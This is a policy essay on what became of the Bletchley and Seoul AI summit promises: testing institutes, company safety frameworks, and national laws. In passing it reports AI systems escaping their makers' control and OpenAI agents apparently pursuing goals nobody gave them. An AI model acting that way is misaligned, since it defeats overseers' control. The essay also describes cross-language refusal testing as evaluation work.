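Governments that are short of expertise can still recognise a danger. Kenya and Nigeria endorsed the Seoul text, and Kenya and South Africa joined the Finnish and Norwegian call in September 2026, though none of the three could test frontier models on the scale that Britain can. They could rely on the International AI Safety Report and, later, on the UN's panel. The shortage matters more when ministers want to decide which test result should stop a release. They then need people who understand the test, and a government without such people has to trust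 either the developer or another country. ASEAN's network could do more to ease this shortage than another paragraph in a declaration would.

When Vietnam chairs APEC in 2027, it could find out whether members' objections explain the forum's silence on problems of controlling AI. Its officials could include the Bletchley Declaration's sentence on these problems in their first draft. Ten APEC members, including China and the United States, endorsed that sentence in November 2023, and New Zealand followed almost a year later. Any government that wanted it removed from the draft would have to ask.

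## What became of the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul?

Most summit promises are too vague for anyone to tell whether they were kept, but two from Bletchley and Seoul can be checked. Governments said they would test the most advanced AI models, and companies said they would publish rules for deciding when a model was too dangerous to build or release.

It is harder to tell whether a summit caused what happened later. Evidence of a link falls into three grades. It shows a documented cause if the people responsible said or wrote that the summit was a reason for what they did. It shows plausible influence if the timing and content fit, but so does another explanation. Otherwise it shows mere sequence, meaning only that one event followed the other.

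### The two institutes

The British government set up a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, with an initial £100 million, before it had announced a summit. In November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute and kept Ian Hogarth as its head. Ritchie and colleagues present the institute and the summit as two parts of Britain's response to ChatGPT. The summit therefore didn't create the institute, but it plausibly influenced it by giving ministers a date by which they needed something to show.

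The United States announced its own institute that same week. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* traces it to the executive order that President Biden had just signed. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) writes that Biden's administration set up its testing to mirror the institutes in Britain and the EU. This can't be right about the EU, whose AI Office opened only in May 2024. British influence is more plausible, because the two governments made their announcements within days of each other, but the firm offers no evidence for it.

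At Bletchley, several governments and leading AI companies also agreed to work together on testing models before and after release. But in April 2024 Politico reported that many companies had not given the institutes access to their best models before release. Nick Clegg of Meta said companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common procedures. Late that year the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, and published their findings.

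The American institute had obtained this access through agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier companies.

A promise to test a model is also much weaker than a promise that it will be safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute's own view that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the score considerably, and no one can foresee every way a model might do harm. They also cite the researcher Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that answers hard questions about biology may still be little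 help to a beginner trying to make a weapon.

### The network agreed in Seoul

The Seoul summit led to the international network of institutes, and this link is documented. At the summit, ten countries and the EU attached a Statement of Intent on AI safety science to their declaration. The Australian government reproduces the text. The network started work that November.

The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy endorsed the Seoul leaders' text but are represented only through the EU. Kenya did not endorse it but joined the network without announcing an institute of its own. The other members' institutes vary greatly in size.

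| Member | Testing body dates from | Reported means |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | About $80 million a year |
| United States | November 2023 | $10 million a year |
| Japan | February 2024 | About 23 staff |
| Singapore | May 2024 | S$10 million a year |
| European Union | May 2024 | Legal powers to demand information and impose fines |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
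| South Korea | November 2024 | 10 to 20 billion won a year and at least 30 staff, as planned |
| France | January 2025 | Not stated |
| Australia | November 2025 | A$29.9 million over four years |

The members have run joint tests. One examined how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in another language. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders and lists six other participants, which do not include the United States. The same three countries led a test of AI agents published in July 2025, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

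In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) reported. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a change of mandate as well as name. The network had formed around safety and would now concentrate on how to measure AI systems well.

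The narrower remit probably made it easier for the United States to stay. Its government had already removed "safety" from the name of its institute, and it hosted the San Diego meeting where the members discussed the new direction. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the institute, wrote that the consensus reached there reflected much of the institute's work, and that the institute would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

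In 2026 the members met in Seoul and finished their first guidance on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute (2026), as the British body is now called. The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), is about tests in which software gives a model many tasks and scores the answers. It covers, among other things, how to define a test's aim and choose a test that fits it. If institutes follow the same method, they should find it easier to use each other's results.

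This is real cooperation, but the members don't decide together whether a company may release a model. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would let a network of institutes pause the development of a model with unacceptable risks, which the existing network can't do.

Governments made another promise in Seoul that fared worse. Ministers from 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, and the UK government said they would work on proposals over the coming months. Neither the Paris statement of February 2025 nor the New Delhi declaration contains any thresholds. Unlike the companies, the ministers had set no firm deadline for their promise.

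### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. Observers took this to mean that the institute would not cover algorithmic bias or freedom of speech. It continued to test models for dangerous abilities, which remained its main work.

The American change was larger. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said. The centre would still test models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Investing News Network reported that it would also look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems and guard against what the administration saw as excessive foreign regulation. The change resulted from a new government in Washington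 rather than anything agreed at a summit.

The institute was renamed again in October 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

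The US centre for AI safety has an important job but is in poor shape. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published in November 2026, reports that the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent agency has filled in since. The centre has stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress asked why. Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, although most leading AI companies are American.

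Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff now report informally to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites an earlier report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear the White House could suppress findings the industry dislikes. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right, but outsiders would find it hard to tell without published results.

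### Why Washington returned to early testing

On his first day in office, Trump cancelled a rule that made AI companies give the government their safety test results. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to let the government examine powerful new models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. He had refused to sign an earlier version on 21 May. According to CIO Dive, technology executives and some of his advisers thought that version's 90-day limit was too long.

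CIO Dive attributes the reversal to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The order therefore came after Bletchley but was not caused by it. Still, because of the institute founded in 2023, the government already had people who knew how to test models. In May the institute signed agreements to test new models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, though NIST later took down the announcement without explaining why.

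The new arrangement is narrower than the one discussed at Bletchley. It covers models based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks, so it would exclude a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a pathogen. The criteria are classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the head of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It recommends that federally funded research centres check the assessments.

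Taking part is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if a major developer declines or if 30 days isn't enough to find problems. It also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to one model with advanced cyber abilities, so the government has not relied only on voluntary cooperation. The Decoder reported that OpenAI called in June for a law making the centre's testing mandatory for the most powerful models.

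### What the companies promised

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Zhipu of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Its main promises work as a sequence:

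1. Each company assesses the risks of its frontier models, including before release.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless it took precautions.
3. It explains what precautions will keep the risk below those thresholds.
4. If no precautions can do this, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Each company was to publish a safety framework containing all this by the next summit, in Paris. The companies also promised to explain how outsiders, such as governments and academics, take part in their assessments.

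The companies' promise is much more specific than anything the governments themselves promised, but it has three weak points. The first is that each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from its government where appropriate. Suppose that a new model helps 30% of untrained volunteers to complete a dangerous laboratory task. Under the same promise, a company with a threshold of 20% would have to hold the model back, but one with a threshold of 60% could release it.

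The commitments also apply only to frontier models, so a company slightly behind the leaders could argue that its models don't qualify. The companies reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain why in public.

Some supporters of the commitments expected regulation as well. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio says other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany the commitments. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, says in the same announcement that the commitments help lay the foundation for national laws.

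### Who met the Paris deadline?

By the time the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, nine of the 16 companies had published a framework and xAI had published a draft.

| Published | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Summer 2024 | Naver |
| Early February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft; xAI (draft) |
| August 2025 | xAI (final version) |
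| Not on METR's 2025 list of published frameworks | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The xAI draft covered only future models, and the company said it would publish a revised version within three months. It took six.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists more companies that joined after the summit. Two of them, Magic and Nvidia, also published frameworks, which brought METR's count of companies with frameworks to 12. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 also counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025.

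The Seoul summit didn't cause the first three frameworks, which already existed. Anthropic had published its policy in September 2023, before Bletchley, and the companies at Seoul in effect agreed to copy what the leaders were already doing. The summit is a documented cause of the group of frameworks published in early February 2025. Amazon and Microsoft refer to the Seoul commitments in theirs, and so many companies would be unlikely to finish in the same few days without a deadline.

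In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the quality of all 12 frameworks. They used 65 criteria based on how other dangerous industries manage risk, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practices from across the 12 frameworks would score 52%, so much of the improvement would require no new practices.

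Almost none of the companies had stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or specified what ability in a model would make them pause its development. Both steps are close to the central promises of Seoul. A low score doesn't show that a company's models are dangerous, and aviation may be too strict a standard for a young industry. But the companies had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold.

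The Future of Life Institute graded eight AI companies on their safety practices in December 2025. Its highest grade was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Where frameworks became law

Since Seoul, lawmakers in several places have turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into legal duties.

| Place | What developers of the most powerful models must do | Applies from | Link to the summits |
|---|---|---|---|
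| European Union | Assess and reduce systemic risks; companies that sign the code of practice must have a safety framework | August 2025 | Documented for one phrase in the AI Act; plausible for the code |
| California | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents | January 2026 | Plausible |
| South Korea | Assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life; report the results to the government | January 2026 | Plausible |
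| New York | Duties modelled on California's | January 2027 | Plausible, through California |

The EU's lawmakers borrowed from Bletchley in the preamble to the AI Act, repeating its phrase about issues of control and attributing the concern to "international approaches". They can't have taken the Act's main duties from Seoul, because they had agreed on those duties in December 2023. EU governments gave the Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies announced their commitments.

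The code of practice came later and resembles the commitments more closely. A company that signs its safety chapter must define levels of risk in advance and may proceed with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. The Seoul commitments may have influenced the code, since Bengio, who had welcomed them, led one of the groups that drafted it. But the drafters could also have learned directly from the companies' frameworks. IBM and Mistral AI, both missing from METR's list, signed the code in 2025, so the EU may get the frameworks that they did not produce by the Paris deadline. Meta, which had published a framework for Paris, refused to sign.

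The work that led to California's law began before the Seoul summit, in February 2024, when state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill that would have required developers to write safety protocols. The governor vetoed it that September and asked experts for advice. One of the three who led that work was Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, who had said in the British government's announcement that the Seoul commitments would play a "central role". Wiener's second bill, which became law in September 2025, drew on the experts' report. The law's opening findings describe large developers' voluntary adoption of frameworks as good industry practice, not as the result of a summit.

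New York's governor signed her state's law in December 2025 and said that it built on California's. Illinois has followed. These later laws are less closely connected to the Seoul commitments, since legislators in either state could have copied California's law without having heard of the commitments.

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act seven months after the country co-hosted the summit. Hosting may have helped, but Korean legislators had been discussing AI bills for years, and the Act's duties differ from the commitments. Under the Act, a company must report to the government on how it manages risk but doesn't have to publish a framework.

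The strongest promise made at Seoul has mostly not become law. California does not forbid a company to release a model that crosses a threshold. It can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its framework, but the company writes that framework itself. A company that promises to stop in dangerous circumstances therefore takes on a legal risk that its rivals can avoid by promising less. The EU code comes closest to the Seoul wording, though it still lets the company decide what counts as an acceptable risk.

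### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety policy, which had been a model for many other companies' policies. The old version committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under the new one it would not necessarily pause if a competitor was close behind. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while the rest went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could be less safe.

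OpenAI had already moved some way in the same direction in April 2025, when it allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

It is debatable whether Anthropic broke its word. The companies at Seoul had allowed themselves to change their approach if they explained the changes, and Anthropic did publish its reasons. A critic could answer that a company may change how it keeps a promise but not drop it, especially one as plain as "not to develop or deploy". The text supports both readings to some extent, because the passage on changes refers to all eight numbered paragraphs, including the one with this promise. The companies did not name anyone in the commitments who could settle the question.

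California's law, which had taken effect less than two months earlier, probably did not cause the change, because Anthropic had already written a separate document to comply with it. Competition is a better explanation, and Scholefield and colleagues include it among the reasons given for wanting agreements between states. A company's pledge depends on what its rivals do, and the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic no assurance that the others would stop too.

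On 29 September 2026 Anthropic signed another voluntary pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company. All six had already accepted the Seoul commitments. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), the companies promised to monitor models during training and use, hire outside assessors and set up independent committees to receive their reports. The article mentions no thresholds and no circumstances in which a company would hold back a model.

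The Associated Press connects this accord to alarming reports of AI systems that had escaped their makers' control, so its only link to Seoul is that it came later. It may go further than Seoul, because outside auditors would check each company. After a White House meeting in early December, the companies agreed to have internal teams and auditors in place by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. The oversight committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027. When the Associated Press wrote about the accord in November, the administration had not said how it would check compliance.

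### The host without a law

The Labour Party won the British election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Ritchie and colleagues noted a year later that the new government had yet to deliver them. The government had still not introduced a bill by autumn 2026, when a parliamentary committee called for a comprehensive AI law.

Britain started the summits and has the best-funded institute in the network, but it has no legal power to make a company let that institute test a model. British ministers have long worried that an early law would slow the industry and soon be out of date. Ritchie and colleagues add that Britain lacks the EU's market size and Washington's direct influence over AI companies, so a strict British law might lead a company to release its models elsewhere first.

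They nevertheless recommend a flexible regulator that would oversee the most advanced AI development according to broad principles. Britain would have an advantage in setting one up, because the institute already employs people who can test the models. So far the institute has depended on companies' goodwill for access to the models, and a company may be least willing to grant it when it expects a bad result.

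## How can one tell whether a declaration changed national policy?

The Seoul summit's influence on the AI laws of South Korea, California and New York is plausible but unproven. Nobody can observe what a country would have done without a declaration, so all evidence that the declaration changed its policy is indirect, but four tests can help.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
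| Timing: which came first? | That a declaration did not cause a policy already in force | That a declaration caused a later policy |
| Borrowed wording: does the national text repeat unusual phrases? | That the drafters used the declaration, or that both texts share a source | That the policy would otherwise have been different in substance |
| Attribution: do the officials responsible credit the declaration? | That they knew of it and thought it worth citing | That it was decisive |
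| Comparison: did endorsers change more than other countries? | That endorsement and change go together | That endorsement caused the change, unless the two groups were otherwise alike |

Comparing dates is most useful for ruling out causes, but it can still mislead because governments prepare for summits. President Biden signed his executive order on AI safety on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Declaration came out. The declaration can't have caused the order, but the approaching summit may have affected when he signed it.

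### Governments endorse what they already mean to do

A declaration can seem to pass all four tests without having changed anything. Suppose a government drafts an AI law in January, endorses a declaration in favour of AI laws in May and passes its own law in December. The timing fits, and the wording may match too if the government's diplomats put phrases from the draft law into the declaration. The minister may credit the declaration in parliament, because a law looks better as part of an international effort. The country will also have an AI law when many countries that did not endorse the declaration have none.

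Political scientists have disagreed for decades about whether international agreements change what states do. In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states may keep most of their international promises because they mainly promise what they would have done anyway. In 2005 Jana von Stein tested this idea on an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments. Beth Simmons had found that countries that accepted the rule restricted these payments less than others did. Von Stein adjusted for the conditions that had led countries to accept the rule and concluded that accepting it had little effect in itself. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that an effect remained when they compared similar countries. Scholars still disagreed about this binding rule with decades of data available, so they are unlikely to be able to tell clearly whether a three-year-old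 declaration changed national policy.

Governments can also adopt similar rules because they share a worry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists Biden's order, the EU's AI Act and a draft Chinese law among the texts that single out AI models by the computing power used to train them. The Bletchley Declaration contains no computing-power threshold. Belfield attributes the rules to governments' national security fears, especially the fear that AI could help people make cyber or biological weapons.

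National laws can also influence international texts. Biden's order set a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations used to train a model, and the AI Act sets one of 10²⁵. Scholefield and colleagues describe these rules as a precedent for proposed treaties, whose thresholds start as low as 10²¹.

### How the OECD's definition reached EU law

The clearest case of borrowed wording is the definition of an AI system. It began in a non-binding recommendation that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019 and revised in November 2023. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares both versions with two later definitions.

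| Text | Where the system's objectives come from | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | Systems "are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| UN scientific panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | "varying degrees of autonomy" |

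The AI Act's definition shares a run of 30 words with the OECD's 2023 version, which can't be a coincidence. The timing also fits. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, its definition referred to "human-defined objectives", as the OECD's did then. The OECD dropped the phrase in November 2023, and the final Act doesn't contain it. EU lawmakers also wrote in the Act's preamble that the definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations.

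Three of the tests therefore show that the OECD shaped the law's wording. But the Commission had proposed the law two and a half years before the revision, so the OECD influenced which systems the law covers, not whether Europe would have one. EU governments also take part in the OECD's work, so they may have influenced the text they later borrowed.

Members of the UN panel kept part of the OECD's wording in their preliminary report of July 2026, writing that AI systems infer from inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content and recommendations. They added "actions" to the outputs, a term that fits AI agents, and described systems that "perceive, learn and act".

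### Did the new definitions remove the makers?

Salvaggio objects that successive definitions of AI have removed the people who build it. In the 2019 version, humans set the objectives and designed the system. The panel's version mentions no humans and describes systems that "learn from experience represented by data", which he thinks makes software sound like a person. He blames this partly on Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, whose warnings concern AI that acts in ways its designers did not foresee. Salvaggio argues that this focus draws attention to what a system can do and away from who built it to do that. Governments will use the panel's report as a reference, so he expects their policies to leave these people out too.

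The best reason for dropping "human-defined objectives" from the OECD's definition of AI is that the phrase was no longer accurate. A modern system can pursue a goal that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents apparently did in the summer of 2026. If the law covered only systems with human-defined objectives, a company could argue that it didn't apply to such an agent. According to the *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024), the OECD revised its definition to reflect the scientific consensus after recent developments, including generative AI.

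A definition only settles what a text covers. The AI Act assigns responsibility separately, through duties for the "providers" who develop AI systems and the "deployers" who use them. EU lawmakers also put the word "designed" back, so the versions of the definition don't change steadily in one direction.

This reply works better for the OECD and the EU than for the UN panel. Unlike a law, the panel's report has no later articles that set out duties, so readers may take more from its description of AI. The panel's members could have mentioned developers and been just as accurate. But they write elsewhere, in a passage Salvaggio quotes with approval, that the main drivers of harm are "design and deployment decisions". His prediction about policy is also untested, since governments have had the report for only a few months.

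### Malaysia and Kenya

The influence of regional texts is harder to trace than that of the OECD's definition. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed their guide on AI in February 2024, and Malaysia published its National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics that September. Each document contains seven principles, and most of them match.

| ASEAN guide | Malaysian guidelines |
|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency |
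| Fairness and equity | Fairness |
| Security and safety; robustness and reliability | Reliability, safety and control |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy and security |
| Accountability and integrity | Accountability |
| Human-centricity | Pursuit of human benefit and happiness |
| No direct counterpart | Inclusiveness |

Malaysia didn't get the seven principles in its national AI guidelines from ASEAN, even though the guidelines came out within seven months of ASEAN's guide and the two lists are similar. Malaysia's AI roadmap for 2021 to 2025 already listed the same seven principles, and six of them closely match principles that Microsoft had published even earlier. The ASEAN guide may have encouraged officials to turn the principles into detailed guidelines, but the similarity isn't evidence that it did.

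Kenya launched a national AI strategy in March 2025, eight months after the African Union adopted its continental one. Kenya's three pillars are digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation, supported by work on governance, skills, investment and ethics. The African Union's aims also include infrastructure, skills and investment, but almost any country planning to develop AI would choose these subjects, so the overlap is weak evidence that Kenya borrowed from the continental strategy. Kenya had also been working on AI for years before that strategy existed. A government taskforce on blockchain and AI reported in 2019.

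A change between drafts, like the one in the EU's definition, would be stronger evidence. If Kenyan officials had added a section after July 2024 that used the African Union's terms, the continental strategy would be the likely source. Without such a change, a national strategy can fit a regional one because the government and the regional body hired similar experts and read the same international guidance.

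### Scoring what the G7 and G20 promised

Two research groups at the University of Toronto publish the best-known scores for whether governments keep summit promises. Their analysts choose some of the G7 or G20 leaders' commitments, then search public records for what each member did afterwards. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite. The groups publish the average score, S, as a percentage equal to 50 × (S + 1).

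| Summit | Promise on AI | Score |
|---|---|---|
| G20, 2023 | Promote international cooperation and further discussion on governing AI | 100% |
| G7, 2024 | Work to ensure that AI fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| G7, 2025 | Sustain investment in helping smaller businesses adopt AI | 88% |
| G7, 2025 | Adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems | 88% |

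These scores are high partly because the promises were easy to keep. Raina and Batra gave all 20 members full marks for the G20's promise. An action didn't have to be new to count, and the evidence for Argentina includes a seminar on web accessibility. For Australia and Brazil it includes signing the Bletchley Declaration, so endorsing one non-binding text counted as evidence of compliance with another. Argentina and Australia also got credit for letting two UN resolutions pass by consensus. Because every member got full marks, the scores can't show which ones changed their policies.

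*2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) gave full marks on the G7's promise on work to any member that took at least four "strong actions", such as funding research on how AI will change jobs or teaching children about AI at school. Every member except France met this standard. However, a large, rich country might well take four such actions in a year without a summit, and the scoring rules count actions whether or not the country had already planned them.

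*2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives the two 2025 scores. Both are for promises about using more AI, so they don't measure progress on safety. The lowest score among the 20 promises assessed was 31%, for a roadmap on markets in critical minerals. That promise required governments to deliver a specific product, which made failure easier to see.

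Counting a partial success as 50% also inflates the percentages. If every member had started work on a promise and none had finished, the group would publish a score of 50% even though no member had kept the promise.

Compliance scores also depend on which promises analysts assess. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, reports average compliance of 92% with the G7's AI commitments, but analysts had assessed only four of the 127 that the G7 had made on AI and quantum technology. *G7 France*, a book for the 2026 summit, reports an average of 74% across 22 assessed promises on digital subjects. Wu and Kaur (2025), in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, explain that the G20 analysts prefer measurable promises that members can at least partly keep within a year. Those criteria are sensible, but they leave out slow and difficult promises. None of the 13 promises the G20 analysts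 scored is about AI.

Kirton, who directs the G20 group, concludes that "what G7 leaders promise together at their summits, their governments then do back home". The compliance scores show only that action came after the promises, and only for a few promises. The G7 Research Group's coding manual includes the words "Inferred Causality" in its heading on the concept of compliance, which is a fair description, since analysts see that action followed a summit and infer that the summit mattered.

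The scores are more useful for finding broken promises. A government that does the opposite of what it promised was clearly not constrained by the promise, whatever its reasons. Comparing the scores with separate measures of what governments did could improve the method. Kirchner made this kind of comparison in *The G20 and global governance*, before the G20 made promises on AI.

### What companies report under the Hiroshima code

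The G7's Hiroshima process produced a voluntary code of conduct in October 2023, with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. G7 governments then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code's use. The OECD uses its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* to ask organisations about their practices in areas such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing.

The first 19 companies' answers appeared in April 2025, according to *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025), in *How are AI developers managing risks*, analysed submissions from 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, though the OECD's website lists 25 reports for the round. The organisations described methods such as adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, according to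 Zawya's reprint of the OECD's announcement, *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). Participants also told the Japanese ministry that preparing a report had benefited their organisations internally.

The code clearly caused these reports, because the questions are built around its actions. It is much less certain whether the code changed how anyone develops AI. Many of the companies already tested their models, and there is no earlier round of reports to compare with. The participants volunteered, so they are probably more careful than average. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the OECD doesn't certify or endorse the organisations it lists.

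The OECD's next review, which will cover reports received by 1 September 2026, could provide better evidence. In its new version of the framework, the OECD invites a wider range of organisations, including those that only use advanced AI, so an average for all participants could change just because the group did. Comparing each company's new answers with its old ones would avoid this problem, although the company might have changed for other reasons, such as the EU's AI Act.

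### Comparing endorsers with everyone else

No study appears to have isolated the effect of an AI declaration on national policy. A simple comparison would start by counting how many endorsers and non-endorsers had a policy before and after a summit. With invented numbers, suppose that 40% of endorsers had an AI law before the summit and 70% two years later, while the share among other countries rose from 10% to 20%. The final gap is 50 percentage points, but 30 of those existed at the start. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases:

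(70 − 40) − (20 − 10) = 20 percentage points

Comparing countries that endorsed a declaration with countries that did not gives a correct estimate of its effect only if the two groups would have made equal progress without it. If the endorsers joined because they were already drafting laws, the true effect could be zero.

Seoul provides a real but small comparison. Eight of the ten countries that endorsed the leaders' declaration now belong in their own right to the network of testing institutes. Of the 17 that endorsed only the ministers' statement, only Kenya does. But the ten were mostly rich countries with AI industries, and three already had institutes. China, which endorsed neither text, launched an AI safety body in February 2025. So signing the leaders' text probably helped a country join the network but wasn't necessary for building a similar institution.

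A better study could compare countries that narrowly missed an invitation with similar ones that received it. But hosts don't publish lists of the countries they considered, and there may be too few near misses for reliable statistics. Researchers would probably learn more from interviews with officials and successive drafts of national laws.

### Why promises without legal force sometimes work

In 2000 Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued that governments often choose soft law for good reasons. Soft law is quicker to agree on than a treaty and easier to revise, which matters when nobody knows how a problem will develop. It can still affect a government that has no legal duty to follow it.

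A declaration can change national policy by saving officials work. Officials who need a definition can copy one that dozens of governments have already accepted, and companies then face similar terms in several countries. This is the best-supported effect of declarations on AI policy, because the OECD's definition is direct evidence of it. Copying works best for technical language that ministers don't feel strongly about.

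Critics can also use a public promise against the government that made it. In 2015 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, cited the Toronto group's figures at the end of a G7 summit and said that Germany, at 87%, had come off "pretty well". But reputation is a weak incentive when the promise is vague, because a government can earn a high score with seminars and speeches.

New offices and fixed deadlines can have more lasting effects. An office has a budget and staff with reasons to continue the work after the ministers who founded it have gone, as the renamed institutes in London and Washington have done. A deadline makes officials finish something. At Kananaskis in June 2025, G7 leaders told ministers to deliver a work plan on AI and energy by the end of the year, and Kirton reports that they produced it in October. The OECD launched its Hiroshima reporting framework in time for the Paris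 summit, according to its *Shaping trustworthy AI*. However, officials may meet a deadline by producing just another text, such as the energy plan, which contains 21 further commitments.

These incentives often fail when a new government sees no value in its predecessor's promises. The Biden administration joined the G20 declaration in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024, two months before President Trump took office. By the following autumn, the United States had a compliance score of 27%, the lowest of the 21 members that Wu and Kaur assessed. None of the promises they scored was about AI, but on his first day in office Trump also cancelled Biden's rule on sharing AI safety tests. A non-binding text offers little protection against such reversals, because the new government doesn't have to withdraw from anything.

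The G7's priorities can shift under the same US president. Trump was in office when Canada hosted the summit at Charlevoix in 2018, before the AI boom, and at Kananaskis in 2025, after it had begun. Kirton classifies 21 of the 24 AI commitments made at Charlevoix as dealing with risk, but only eight of the 47 in the leaders' AI statement at Kananaskis. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, found that leaders at Kananaskis had hardly discussed how to govern the most advanced models, although the G7 had written the Hiroshima code for their developers less than two years before. When so few commitments deal with risk, leaders can keep most of them and still do little about it.
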